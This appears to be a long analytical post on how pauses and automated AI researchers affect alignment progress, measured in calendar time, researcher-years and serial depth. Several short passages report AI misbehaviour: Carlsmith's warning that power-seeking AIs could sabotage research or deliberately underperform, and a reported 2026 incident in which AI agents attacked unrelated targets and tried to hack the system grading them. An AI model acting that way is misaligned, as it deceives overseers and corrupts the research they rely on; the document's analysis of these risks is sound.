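His examples of slow work include foundational research, doctorates and founding new fields, and he thinks people who work on AI risk probably underrate all of these. He adds that direct work on AI safety gains value now because it is more neglected than it will be later. In some cases this matters more than the risk of finishing too late, and it partly offsets the discount he suggested in 2014, when advanced AI also seemed further away.

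### What a lost week costs

Losing a week loses more labour when the field is larger. If the week comes off the end of the period, when the example field has 930 people, a project that brings AGI a week closer must produce about 18 researcher-years of useful alignment work to replace the lost labour. If the week comes off the beginning, when the field has 100 people, two researcher-years are enough. Speeding up AI is worthwhile if the project at least replaces the lost labour and the longest chain would be finished with time to spare, or if most of the chain is waiting for systems that the project would bring forward by more than it brings forward AGI.

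Losing a week before AGI in exchange for more alignment work is a bad trade if people could be working on the serial chain now and would only just finish it in time, because no amount of parallelizable work can make up for the lost week. If the chain has time to spare, the trade is still bad when the project brings AGI closer just as the field is becoming large and well informed, unless the project produces a great deal of alignment work. If the chain is far too long to finish in time, like the 100-year one in the alignment model, losing a week makes little difference to it.

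Since nobody knows the length of the chain, the serial loss from having one week less is the chance that the chain would have been finished in the final week before AGI. Someone who thinks the finishing date is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 50 years should put this chance at about 0.04 percent for one week and 4 percent for two years. For them, a project that loses a week is worthwhile if its alignment work raises the chance of success by more than 0.04 percentage points, after subtracting the effect of the labour lost in that week. Someone who is confident that the chain will be finished within a few months of AGI should require a much larger gain. If the finishing date is equally likely to fall at any time in a particular six months, and AGI is due within that period, each lost week lowers the chance of success by almost 4 percentage points.

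One reader asked Soares to quantify his side of the trade, so that people who disagreed with him could judge how much he would value a concession. The reader suggested that each doubling of the time between people understanding roughly how AGI will work and the arrival of strongly superhuman AI might be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the value of the future. Another participant expected that time to be negative, because people would build superintelligence before they understood what it was made of. In that case, the study of advanced systems would begin too late to add to the chain, and only the earlier years would count.

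## What does a pause buy in each unit?

Suppose governments halt capabilities research for one year while 1,000 alignment researchers keep working, and this delays AGI by exactly a year. The pause adds one year of calendar time, 1,000 researcher-years, and at most one serial year at human speed. With 10,000 researchers, it would add 10,000 researcher-years but still at most one serial year.

A one-year pause adds at most one serial year, because the longest chain of dependent steps advances only while somebody is working on it. If people neglect that chain for half the pause, it advances by six months. The table shows how each part of the gain can shrink.

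| What happens | Calendar time gained | Researcher-years gained | Serial years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps working | 1 year | 1,000 | Up to 1 |
| Funding falls by 30 percent at the start | 1 year | 700 | Up to 1, if funders protect the longest chain |
| 200 people leave halfway through | 1 year | 900 | Up to 1, minus any time that successors on the chain need to catch up |
| After three months, the next step on the chain needs a model that the pause forbids | 1 year | 1,000, but only for other tasks after month three | Up to a quarter |
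| Half the usual capabilities progress continues | 6 months | 500 | Up to a half |

Funding might fall because a pause could scare off investors in AI companies, which employ many alignment researchers. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the forum writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends in the short run on the momentum of investment, which would be hard to restore once a pause had broken it. The likely result would be an "AI winter", a long slump in AI funding. Wolajacy offers this as an argument against pausing, believing that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. A winter would reduce the alignment labour done each year, but it could delay AGI by much more than the planned year, so the field might lose researcher-years and gain serial years.

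Calls for a pause might also bring more money to AI safety, even if no pause follows, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Idle capabilities researchers might switch fields. If 1,000 of them did, they would double the labour in the example once trained, but the chain would still advance by at most a year.

The departures also reduce research effort after the pause ends. If AGI arrives five years later and the 200 people never come back, the field loses another 1,000 researcher-years, which is more than the 900 it gained.

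Whether the pause blocks the next step depends on what it forbids. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) distinguishes a simple halt to progress from an arrangement that also lets alignment research continue and approves further advances once they are safe enough. He thinks the second is harder for countries to set up together, partly because they might have to share algorithms and other secrets. The pause that is easier to set up is therefore also more likely to stop a chain of research steps that needs a new model.

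The last row of the table describes what Bostrom calls an overhang. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, developers can catch up quickly when it ends. The alignment field gains a year now but loses six months later, which is a net loss if later work is more valuable by as much as Christiano thought.

### Early and late pauses

A month in which AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people holds about four serial years of pure thought. It has room for only two rounds of an experiment that takes two weeks, since faster thinking does not speed up the experiment. The table compares an early pause, with 1,000 people, to two late ones, with 10,000 AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. (The number of AI researchers is only an illustration.)

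| Pause | Researcher-years | Serial years of pure thought | Two-week experiments in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, one year | 1,000 | 1 | At most 26 |
| Late, one month | About 42,000 | About 4 | 2 |
| Late, one year | 500,000 | 50 | At most 26 |

The late month advances the rest of the chain four times as far as the early year if the chain is only thinking, but the early year is better if the chain consists of experiments. Even if people needed six weeks to think between experiments, they could finish six rounds in the year, compared with two in the late month. This advantage disappears if present models are too different from later ones for the experiments to be informative.

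In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 had this problem. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By September 2026, he thought the current models could teach researchers a great deal, and he wanted to slow down. On this view, a pause that began now would already be fairly late.

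Others would wait longer before pausing. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* listed, among the reasons people gave for not slowing down yet, that safety work may be most useful just before anyone builds the dangerous systems, so developers should approach that point and then halt. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a similar plan for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. The company would keep going until its AIs were capable enough to take over managing AI development, then use most of its lead to make them trustworthy enough to do so. Slowing down later lets its AIs speed up safety work more and lets researchers study more powerful systems.

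The same plan includes a reason not to wait too long. Human understanding is expected to become the limit beyond that point. Smarter AIs would not get more research done, because people would have to hold them back until they understood enough of the work to know it was correct. The chain would then include steps at human speed, so 50 serial years of AI thought could have to wait for one year of human reading.

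### Whether the late pause happens

Katja Grace argues for pausing as soon as possible in *AI pause the case for ASAP*. She doubts that people can stop AI development the moment they decide to, since stopping takes time and systems would keep getting more dangerous meanwhile. She also thinks a first pause would make a second more likely, because it would build the machinery for pausing and show the public that a pause is possible. She rejects the idea that society has a fixed amount of "pausing credit" that an early pause would use up.

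One reader replied that the main obstacle is that few people yet believe AI will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous, rather than a feeling of powerlessness, though this is changing fast. The reader also thought that building the machinery would help even if nobody used it yet, and expected the best time for a pause to be more than a year away. In contrast to Grace, Bostrom suggests that people might decide an early pause was pointless and be less willing to pause again.

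A late pause may also be short. A company that leads its competitors can stop without any new law, but only until one of them catches up, and Bostrom puts the present lead at a few months. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a pause can't be timed precisely because nobody knows exactly when the critical period will come. It argues instead for limits on capabilities that rise at an adjustable rate.

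In the table, a late one-month pause allows about four times as much serial thought as an early one-year pause. If the two pauses do not affect each other, waiting therefore has the higher expected value for pure thought unless the late pause is less than about a quarter as likely as the early one. If Grace is right that an early pause makes a late one more likely, there is no need to choose between them.

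This comparison assumes that the AI researchers do honest work. Carlsmith warns that AIs seeking power could sabotage their research or deliberately perform below their ability. Amodei reports related behaviour in a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack into the system that graded them.

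Bad results do more damage to a chain than to parallel work. Suppose one result in twenty contains an unnoticed fault. If the results are independent, about 5 percent of the work is lost. But in a chain of forty steps, each relying on the one before, the chance that every step is sound is 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 13 percent. People could check each step, but if each check took a week, a one-month pause would leave time for only about four steps.

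Participants in a debate in *We can pause early (before AIs pose significant risk) at little cost* disagreed about whether dangerous AIs or AIs that greatly speed up research would come first. One thought that AIs were improving faster at research skills such as programming and mathematics than they were becoming misaligned or better at secret sabotage, which would leave a period when they were both useful and fairly safe. Another guessed that dangerous AIs would come first, and pointed out that the harmlessness of current AIs is little evidence about AIs that could double the speed of important alignment research. If the second participant is right, a pause late enough to include 50-fold thinking would be too late to be safe.

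### Adding to later work or multiplying it

If AI researchers will do 500,000 researcher-years of work in one year, the 1,000 from an early pause look negligible. In *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel reports hearing that most of the relevant safety work will happen at "crunch time" and that present work is marginal. He finds a similar assumption among people who campaign for a pause instead of doing research. Most of them admit that a pause can't last forever, so unless they expect a very long one, they must be counting on research to go faster later.

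He calls this the additive model because it sums human and AI work. In his multiplicative model, humans supervise AIs much as a professor supervises graduate students, so the AI work is worth more when the humans understand the subject better.

Whether an early or a late pause is worth more can depend on the model. Suppose people have done about 10,000 researcher-years of safety work so far, as Dearnaley estimates, and AIs will later do 500,000. An early year with 1,000 people adds 1,000 to the human total, while a late month with the AI researchers in the table adds about 42,000 to the AI total. In the additive model, the late month is worth 42 times as much. In the multiplicative model, the early year is worth slightly more, because it raises the human factor by 10 percent and the late month raises the AI factor by 8 percent.

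A commenter doubted that human supervision would be the limit for long. People could study a particular problem now to supervise AIs working on it later. But the commenter expected more benefit from general methods for overseeing AIs, such as monitoring their reasoning, because these would let people use more powerful models at the same risk of catastrophe. Someone replied that nobody can tell whether the risk is the same, because experts' estimates of the chance of doom range from 0.0001 to 99 percent. The commenter answered that people would only need to compare particular models in particular uses, where experts should disagree less.

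Another reader asked whether current research was valuable mainly for training researchers. Gietelink Oldenziel had not meant that, but he accepted it as a valid reading and thought both the training and the results mattered. If the training matters most, a pause that drives experienced people out could leave the field worse off than no pause, even if the papers survive.

Neither model accounts for the order in which the work has to be done. The commenter who favoured oversight methods came closer by listing what people should work on before AIs take over most research. The list included problems that AIs will not speed up much, such as very conceptual ones, and problems that a few years of hard work could turn into ones that AIs can speed up. Problems of the second kind are early steps in a chain. If people skip them, the AIs may be unable to start the later steps, however many researcher-years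 they have.

*Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* describes an argument that some research needs one person to think deeply and combine ideas, which has historically taken decades. If so, an early one-year pause gives that person only a small part of the time they need.

### Bostrom's model of the best delay

Bostrom asks how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence, leaving aside future generations. He assumes they would live another 40 years on average without it and 1,400 with it, because medicine would stop ageing. Waiting gives safety research time to reduce the risk that the launch kills everyone, but people continue to die in the meantime.

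In his basic model, a launch after *t* years carries a risk of

P(*t*) = *p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *g*)<sup>*t*</sup>

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the risk of launching now and *g* is the share of the remaining risk that a year of safety work removes. If *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400) and *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the best delay is

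*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)/(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With a starting risk of 50 percent, people should launch immediately if the risk falls by 1 percent a year, because waiting gains them too little. They should wait 9.4 years if it falls by 10 percent a year, 3.9 years at 50 percent, and 1.7 years at 90 percent.

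The model measures safety progress per calendar year and has no term for the number of researchers. If the field doubles in size and the work divides perfectly, *r* doubles, and the annual fall in risk goes from 10 percent to 19 percent. The best delay drops from 9.4 years to 7.5, and the risk at launch drops from 19 percent to 10 percent. If the work is entirely serial, doubling the field does not change these figures.

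The formula also assumes that every year of waiting makes the launch somewhat safer, but a long chain might bring no benefit until the last step. Suppose the risk stays at 50 percent until researchers finish a 15-year chain, then falls to 5 percent. At Bostrom's death rates, people can expect 700 more years of life on average if they launch now, about 560 if they wait 9.4 years, and about 930 if they wait 15. In this case a 9.4-year pause is worse than none, while a 15-year pause is better than either.

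Bostrom's more detailed model divides the time into phases. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors, so the risk falls by, for example, 5 percent a year. Once they have AGI itself, the risk falls by 70 percent a year for 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the next five years, and 2 percent a year after that. The first 0.3 years with AGI remove 30 percent of the risk, whereas five years of work before AGI remove 23 percent.

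If AGI is five years away, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best pause after it arrives at 3.6 months for a starting risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 50 percent and 5.7 years for 99 percent. Across the paper's scenarios, the best pause is very often 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years. Progress enters a slower phase at each of these points, so the recommended pauses largely reflect how long Bostrom assumed it would stay fast.

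Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should hurry to AGI and then pause before deploying it widely. With AGI five years away and a starting risk of 20 percent, the best plan, if people could choose both dates, would be to skip the five years and launch after a pause of 1.3 years. That works only if the fast progress after AGI does not depend on the skipped work. In the model, each phase removes its share of the risk whatever came before, so early work does not speed up later work. If researchers need early theory to make sense of the new system, hurrying would also slow progress during the pause. Bostrom stresses that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

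### Other proposals and their units

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) sorts strategies by how much political will they need and gives the calendar time each provides for safety work. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and provides ten years. In Plan B, the American government secures one to three years. Plan C depends on a leading company's head start of two to nine months.

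AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario of a plan A in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the two countries would pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs match the best human minds. They would then spend about ten years using those AIs in guarded data centres to solve alignment, though *AI 2040* guesses that people could trust the AIs with some powers of government by 2040. Alexander expects "tens of billions of researcher-years" of alignment work.

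That total doesn't determine the serial depth. Two billion AIs working at human speed for ten years would do 20 billion researcher-years of work but advance a chain by at most ten serial years. Forty million AIs that think 50 times as fast would do the same amount of work in that time and could advance a chain of pure thought by 500 serial years.

Alexander's reasons for not pausing longer all concern calendar time. Arms agreements tend to break down, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The planners expect that a country could hide about 1.5 percent of its chips, which might produce a dangerous AI after somewhat more than a decade. Better chips and algorithms will also eventually let people train dangerous AI on equipment inspectors couldn't track. The alignment work must therefore fit into a decade or two, whatever its serial depth. The review *Plan A by AI 2040* adds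 that the rate of AI progress should change as people learn how difficult alignment is.

Amodei proposes slowing down without stopping the training of new models. He thinks even an extra "year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment.

| Proposal | Length | Measure of safety progress | Left unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
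| Greenblatt, 2025 | 10 years, 1–3 years or 2–9 months | Calendar time | Researcher-years and serial depth |
| Bostrom, 2026 | Often months to a few years, once AGI exists | Percentage fall in risk per calendar year | Researcher-years and serial depth |
| AI Futures Project, July 2026 | Superintelligence delayed by 10 years | Calendar time, with Alexander's tens of billions of researcher-years | Serial depth |
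| Amodei, September 2026 | 1–2 extra years | Calendar time | Researcher-years and serial depth |

Carlsmith, who favours restraint even if AIs do all the alignment research, thinks algorithms are much harder to control than chips. As algorithms improve, any computing power outside the agreement's control becomes more dangerous, which could limit how long a pause lasts.

### Two arguments that fail

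A one-year pause with 1,000 researchers would add a tenth to all the safety work ever done, on Dearnaley's estimate, but that is not a good reason to pause. If the work divides well and AGI is at least ten years away, funders can get the same 1,000 researcher-years without a pause by hiring 100 more people for ten years. If the work doesn't divide, the total number of researcher-years doesn't matter, and the pause adds at most one serial year. That year may be well worth having, but a supporter of the pause would have to show that the chain of steps that must be done in order can be finished with it and not without it.

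If AIs will soon do 1,000 researcher-years of alignment work in a week, as an opponent of a pause might argue, then a year's pause now would save only a week later on parallelizable work. It could save more on serial work, because the AIs could be 52,000 copies working at human speed, as in Leike's example, and those would need a full year to replace one serial year. To replace it in a week, they would have to think 52 times as fast as people, and no step in that part of the chain could require waiting for an experiment.

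## Do automated researchers add serial depth or only researcher-years?

A company can run many copies of an automated researcher, and each copy can think faster than a person and may be better at judging what to try next. Chan et al. (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect each new generation of AI to bring all three advantages. Extra copies add researcher-years. Faster thinking completes more of the longest chain of steps that must be done in order in each calendar year. Better judgement can shorten that chain, because the researcher can skip steps it recognises as unnecessary.

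### One step of the chain

Suppose a research step requires ten months of thought from a human and then a two-month experiment. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast finishes the thought in 0.2 months, or about six days, but waits just as long for the experiment. The step takes it 2.2 months instead of twelve, so it is about 5.5 times as fast overall. Even unlimited thinking speed would make it only six times as fast.

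| Researchers | Thought | Experiment | Whole step | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10 months | 2 months | 12 months | 1 |
| 1,000 copies at human speed | 10 months | 2 months | 12 months | 1 |
| 50 times human speed, any number of copies | 0.2 months | 2 months | 2.2 months | 5.5 |
| 50 times human speed, experiment split into two halves | 0.2 months | 1 month | 1.2 months | 10 |
| 50 times human speed, experiment unnecessary | 0.2 months | None | 0.2 months | 60 |

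Extra copies don't help in the second and third rows because the example treats the thought as a single line of reasoning and the experiment as a single trial. They would help if the experiment compared twelve training methods, but not if it were one long training run.

A company can, to some extent, run fewer copies of an AI at higher speed. In an online debate about automated AI research, one participant imagined AIs that supply 900 times as much labour as people do. Their owner could run them as 30 times as many researchers, each working 30 times as fast. A single line of thought would then take a thirtieth of the time, which 900 times as many researchers at human speed could not achieve.

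Speed helps little without competence, as another exchange in that debate illustrated. A sceptic argued that if AI gives no help with tasks that make up 1 percent of the work, progress can speed up at most a hundredfold. The reply was that AIs that were only as good as people at those tasks but 30 times as fast would raise the limit to 3,000. The sceptic, however, was thinking of AIs that are worse than people at something essential, such as choosing experiments, and even a great many fast AIs of that kind might still have to wait for a person to choose.

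### What better judgement is worth

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this kind of judgement, which AI researchers call research taste, in a unit close to serial depth. It used eight tasks from AI research, including choosing training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same second AI wrote the code in every run. Experiments ran one at a time on a single chip for up to 40 hours in total. Human experts attempted the tasks under the same conditions. A model that matched the best human score on a task in half the chip time the expert had used had a multiplier of two.

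Because the experiments ran in sequence, a multiplier of two halves the waiting time, not the hardware needed. Jaffe and Sherburn stress that time and hardware are not interchangeable. A longer run gives a researcher more rounds of learning from results, whereas a larger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

The best of 20 models, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. In the worked step, that multiplier would cut the two months of experiment to about 26 days. The whole step would then take a little over a month, and the speedup would rise from 5.5 to about 11. Once thinking is fast, this modest gain in judgement shortens the step far more than any further gain in thinking speed.

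More thinking may also reduce the need for experiments. In one test, an older model, Opus 5.0, had to keep thinking between experiments instead of sitting idle. It often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early, and the chip time it needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of about 1.4. This is weak evidence, because the confidence interval includes no gain, but it suggests that fast thinking could shorten the experimental part of the chain even though it can't make the experiments themselves run faster.

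Models have improved much faster at reaching an expert's score quickly than at surpassing it. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the final result has doubled about every fifteen months. Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI to sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, and it found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so the tasks probably did not call for new concepts. A multiplier measured on these tasks may therefore not apply to the conceptual revolutions that Soares expects alignment to need.

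### Three imaginary companies

A 2025 thought experiment combines copies, speed and ability. It compares three AI companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of work by an H100 (an AI chip), but very different amounts of time and staff.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
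| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Typical of a leading company after rapid hiring | Level of the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

AutomatedCorp represents a future company whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so its 50 years of work fit into one calendar year. The two researchers who devised the comparison guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves in its week. On that guess, losing time, staff and talent slows progress at least tenfold. They argue that gaining time, staff and talent should speed up progress by at least as much, and their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

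They argue for symmetry by imagining aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people. NormalCorp would look to these aliens much as AutomatedCorp looks to humans. The two jumps should be worth similar amounts unless there is reason to think that extra speed stops being useful at about the human level.

The guess of 20 is well below 50, even though AutomatedCorp also has 50 times the staff, because the faster researchers share the same computing power. Treating their one year as 50 real years slightly overstates what they can do. A company with 50 real years could spend five of them training a model on 50,000 chips. AutomatedCorp would have only a tenth of a year for that run, so it would need 2.5 million chips and a way to divide the training among them. The proposers therefore tell readers to ignore the advantage of having more time for training runs. In one year, AutomatedCorp can do up to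 50 serial years of pure thought, but only one year of experiments that cannot be split.

The factor of 50 also includes gains other than faster thinking. About a factor of three comes from working day and night, and some of the rest comes from better coordination, so the AIs would be at most about 17 times as fast per hour worked. For a chain of thought, working day and night helps as much as an equal gain in thinking speed, because a human researcher's chain of thought stops during sleep.

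One critic thought a tenfold speedup more likely than a 20-fold one, because a thousand research groups working in parallel might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. The reply was that such duplication reduces the benefit of adding copies but not the benefit of speed. With a parallelization exponent of 0.4, having 50 times as many workers is equivalent to working 50<sup>0.4</sup>, or about five, times as fast, while the AIs' own 50-fold speed still counts in full. With an exponent of 0.75, the extra workers would be equivalent to working about 19 times as fast, so estimates of what copies add depend heavily on the exponent.

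Another critic argued that SlowCorp would do badly mainly because its circumstances are strange: it has 625,000 chips per employee and cannot finish an ordinary large training run in a week. Today's research practices suit today's mix of labour and computing, and no company could change them overnight. If AI research had always had SlowCorp's mix, the critic said, companies would have learned to spread a training run over enough chips to finish it in a day, and they would have automated more of the routine experiments. SlowCorp would then lose less by being slow and, by symmetry, AutomatedCorp would gain less. The proposers had pointed out that the computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, but that growth took over a decade, which gave the field time to adapt.

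The objection should give some hope to anyone worried about serial depth. If companies could learn to finish a months-long training run in a day, then part of the current wait for experiments comes from habit, and researchers with 50 years to think would have time to change that habit.

### A ceiling on useful copies

Economic models of automated research mostly count copies of AI researchers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, for example, predicts that soon after AI can do the research itself, companies will run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The standard models set no limit on how many researchers can be useful at once.

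Trammell replaces the number of researchers in these models with either the raw research effort available or the level of "parallelization technology", whichever is smaller. The latter is his term for the means of dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. One of his examples is Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents. If the existing tools can make use of only 10,000 researchers, another 10,000 add nothing until the tools improve. Improving the tools is itself a research problem with the same limits.

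The pace of progress after full automation then depends on how quickly the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the number of researchers, the standard prediction still holds. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, progress can still explode, but more slowly. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may produce faster growth that doesn't keep accelerating.

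Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer than the means of coordinating them, so past growth is weak evidence about which case applies. AI could raise the ceiling a lot at once. New copies can start with the same knowledge as existing ones and can immediately share code and experiment records, which would remove much of the training time that Brooks described. Copies of one model currently tend to make the same mistakes, but Trammell expects developers eventually to build AI teams that think more diversely than human teams.

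Either poor coordination or serial depth could be keeping the ceiling low. Researchers could try to separate the two by studying past improvements to an AI system. Improvements that work without the others could have been made at the same time, but those that work only in combination probably had to be made in order.

Human labour can also limit research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes progress that makes AI labour more plentiful from progress that lets AI do more kinds of research task. As long as people have to do some of the tasks, more AI labour can only bring research capacity closer to a fixed maximum. In the simplest case, where no task can substitute for another, a thousand people whose AIs do 90 percent of the tasks can achieve at most what 10,000 people could without AI. If the AIs do 99 percent, the maximum is what 100,000 people could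 achieve.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

If each AI system helps to build the next, the generations come one after another. Ord (2026) calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the "generation time", and argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that most models of runaway AI progress neglect it.

He illustrates its importance with a calculation by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AIs running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years, but the researchers are then twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years. But if every doubling takes at least three months, only five fit, and computers are 32 times as fast after four years. Their speed then grows 16-fold every year, which is still extraordinary,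 but it never becomes infinite.

Ord proves that capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the time per improvement loop shrinks towards zero quickly enough, however large the improvement from each loop. Revising the software around a model can take an AI seconds, training a new model takes months, and replacing the machines that make the most advanced chips takes decades. The shortest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly. He also thinks each of the other loops probably has a minimum length.

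Progress can be fast even if generation times have a minimum. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speedup would bring a decade of AI progress every year. He suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, which would let outsiders directly measure one serial step.

Alignment researchers who want each AI to help align its successor, as Leike proposed, have to go through the same loop. If a new generation takes one month to build and six weeks to check, checking becomes the slowest step, and a company that doesn't wait for it will build on systems that nobody has finished checking.

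### Three hundred years in a decade

Forecasts of automated research often use "years" in another sense. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) calculate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring more than 300 years of technological progress in a decade, even on assumptions they consider conservative. Those years measure output at the recent rate of progress and don't correspond to serial years.

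The calculation begins when AIs can collectively do as much research as people. Research effort then grows fivefold every year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years. With a parallelization exponent of 0.75 and an allowance for ideas getting harder to find, this raises the level of technology about 50-fold. At recent rates, the number of human researchers grows by 4 percent a year and technology by 1.25 percent, so a 50-fold rise would take a little over 300 years. By then the number of human researchers would have grown more than 100,000-fold.

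The calculation does not depend on how fast any one researcher thinks. If the AIs were copies working at human speed, the decade would contain 300 years of progress but only ten serial years. To fit 300 serial years into the decade, they would have to work 30 times as fast as people and never wait for anything.

One of the paper's examples shows how automation can add many researcher-years without adding much serial depth. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which in some ways replaces millions of researcher-years of laboratory work. But most of those structures don't depend on each other, so enough laboratories could have worked on them at the same time.

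MacAskill and Moorhouse consider serial experiments in a footnote. They assume there that researchers take the most divisible tasks first, so each newcomer finds less work that can be done in parallel. Multiplying research effort by ten million then speeds up progress about 13-fold. With their original exponent, it would speed up progress about 180,000-fold before ideas got harder to find. They concede that under the footnote's assumption, the case for even a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear.

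In the main text they answer that slow fields cannot hold back the average. Even if medicine made no progress, there might still be a century of progress overall if mathematics and computer science advanced enough. This argument works when progress is added up across fields, but not when each step depends on the one before. If aligning AI requires one slow step, rapid progress elsewhere does not complete that step.

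Their other answer also applies to chains. When experiments are scarce but thinking is abundant, AIs could do the equivalent of millions of researcher-years of work designing the most informative experiments and extracting as much as possible from the data. This vast amount of parallel work might remove a few serial steps.

### What the proofs of autumn 2026 show

Mathematics best shows how fast AI can get through deep theory, because nobody has to wait for an experiment. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

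Only three months earlier, the prospects had looked poor. In August, Claude had improved a partial result about the hypothesis after trying 650 ideas that failed and having 60 copies of itself do the vetting. Scientific American quoted the mathematician James Maynard, who saw "no pathway" from any of those approaches to the hypothesis itself. He may have been right about those approaches, but as a forecast of how long the remaining chain was, his verdict would have been badly wrong.

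The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report that contrasts Alpöge's repeated, expert-guided work with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Other deep results came within days. A research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the power of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. Anthropic says an internal Claude model found the core of an unexpectedly fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, with no human input.

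These results count against the view that deep theoretical work must take decades. They are weaker evidence of how much of the gain came from speed. Claude's 650 failed ideas and 60 copies look like a parallel search, and nobody has published how much of the later work on the Riemann hypothesis had to happen in order. Formalizing a proof that people have already found is quicker still. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude produced a complete Lean proof of the theorem in about eleven days.

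Claude also started near the end of a long chain of human work. A number theorist whom Torres cites thought the Riemann proof drew on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The hypothesis had also already been stated exactly. Soares's examples, such as general relativity, are mainly about finding the right concepts, and a proof of an old conjecture is only indirect evidence about whether Claude can do that. The proof would be stronger evidence if mathematicians found that Claude had needed to develop new concepts for it.

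### Whether alignment has such checks

Automatic checking allowed people to trust a very long chain of reasoning almost at once. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the day after Alpöge released it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that one checker went through the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. If each declaration had even a one-in-a-million chance of containing an unnoticed fatal error, the whole chain would have only about a 23 percent chance of being sound, so people could hardly have relied on it without the checker.

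But a checker can only confirm that a proof establishes a particular statement. The first of the four criteria applied by the communities around Lean and its main library, Mathlib, was that the statement be the right one. The Riemann hypothesis met this easily because experts had already vetted the formal version in Mathlib. Nobody has a comparable statement of what it means for an AI to be aligned. A flawless proof about a bad definition would meet the other three criteria and might leave people less safe, because they would trust it.

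Some alignment research has a weaker kind of check, a score such as how often a model cheats, and AIs can work quickly to improve that score. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of their tasks, and the models' multipliers fell to roughly half. Opus 5.0's fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few for statistical confidence. The models almost always built their own substitute tests, but those built by the weaker model, Opus 4.5, often predicted the true score poorly. An alignment researcher who has to invent a measure of safety is in the same position, except that there may be no true score to compare it with.

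Judging results is also a weak point. The best human experts first measured how much a score varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation, so it could build on lucky results without noticing.

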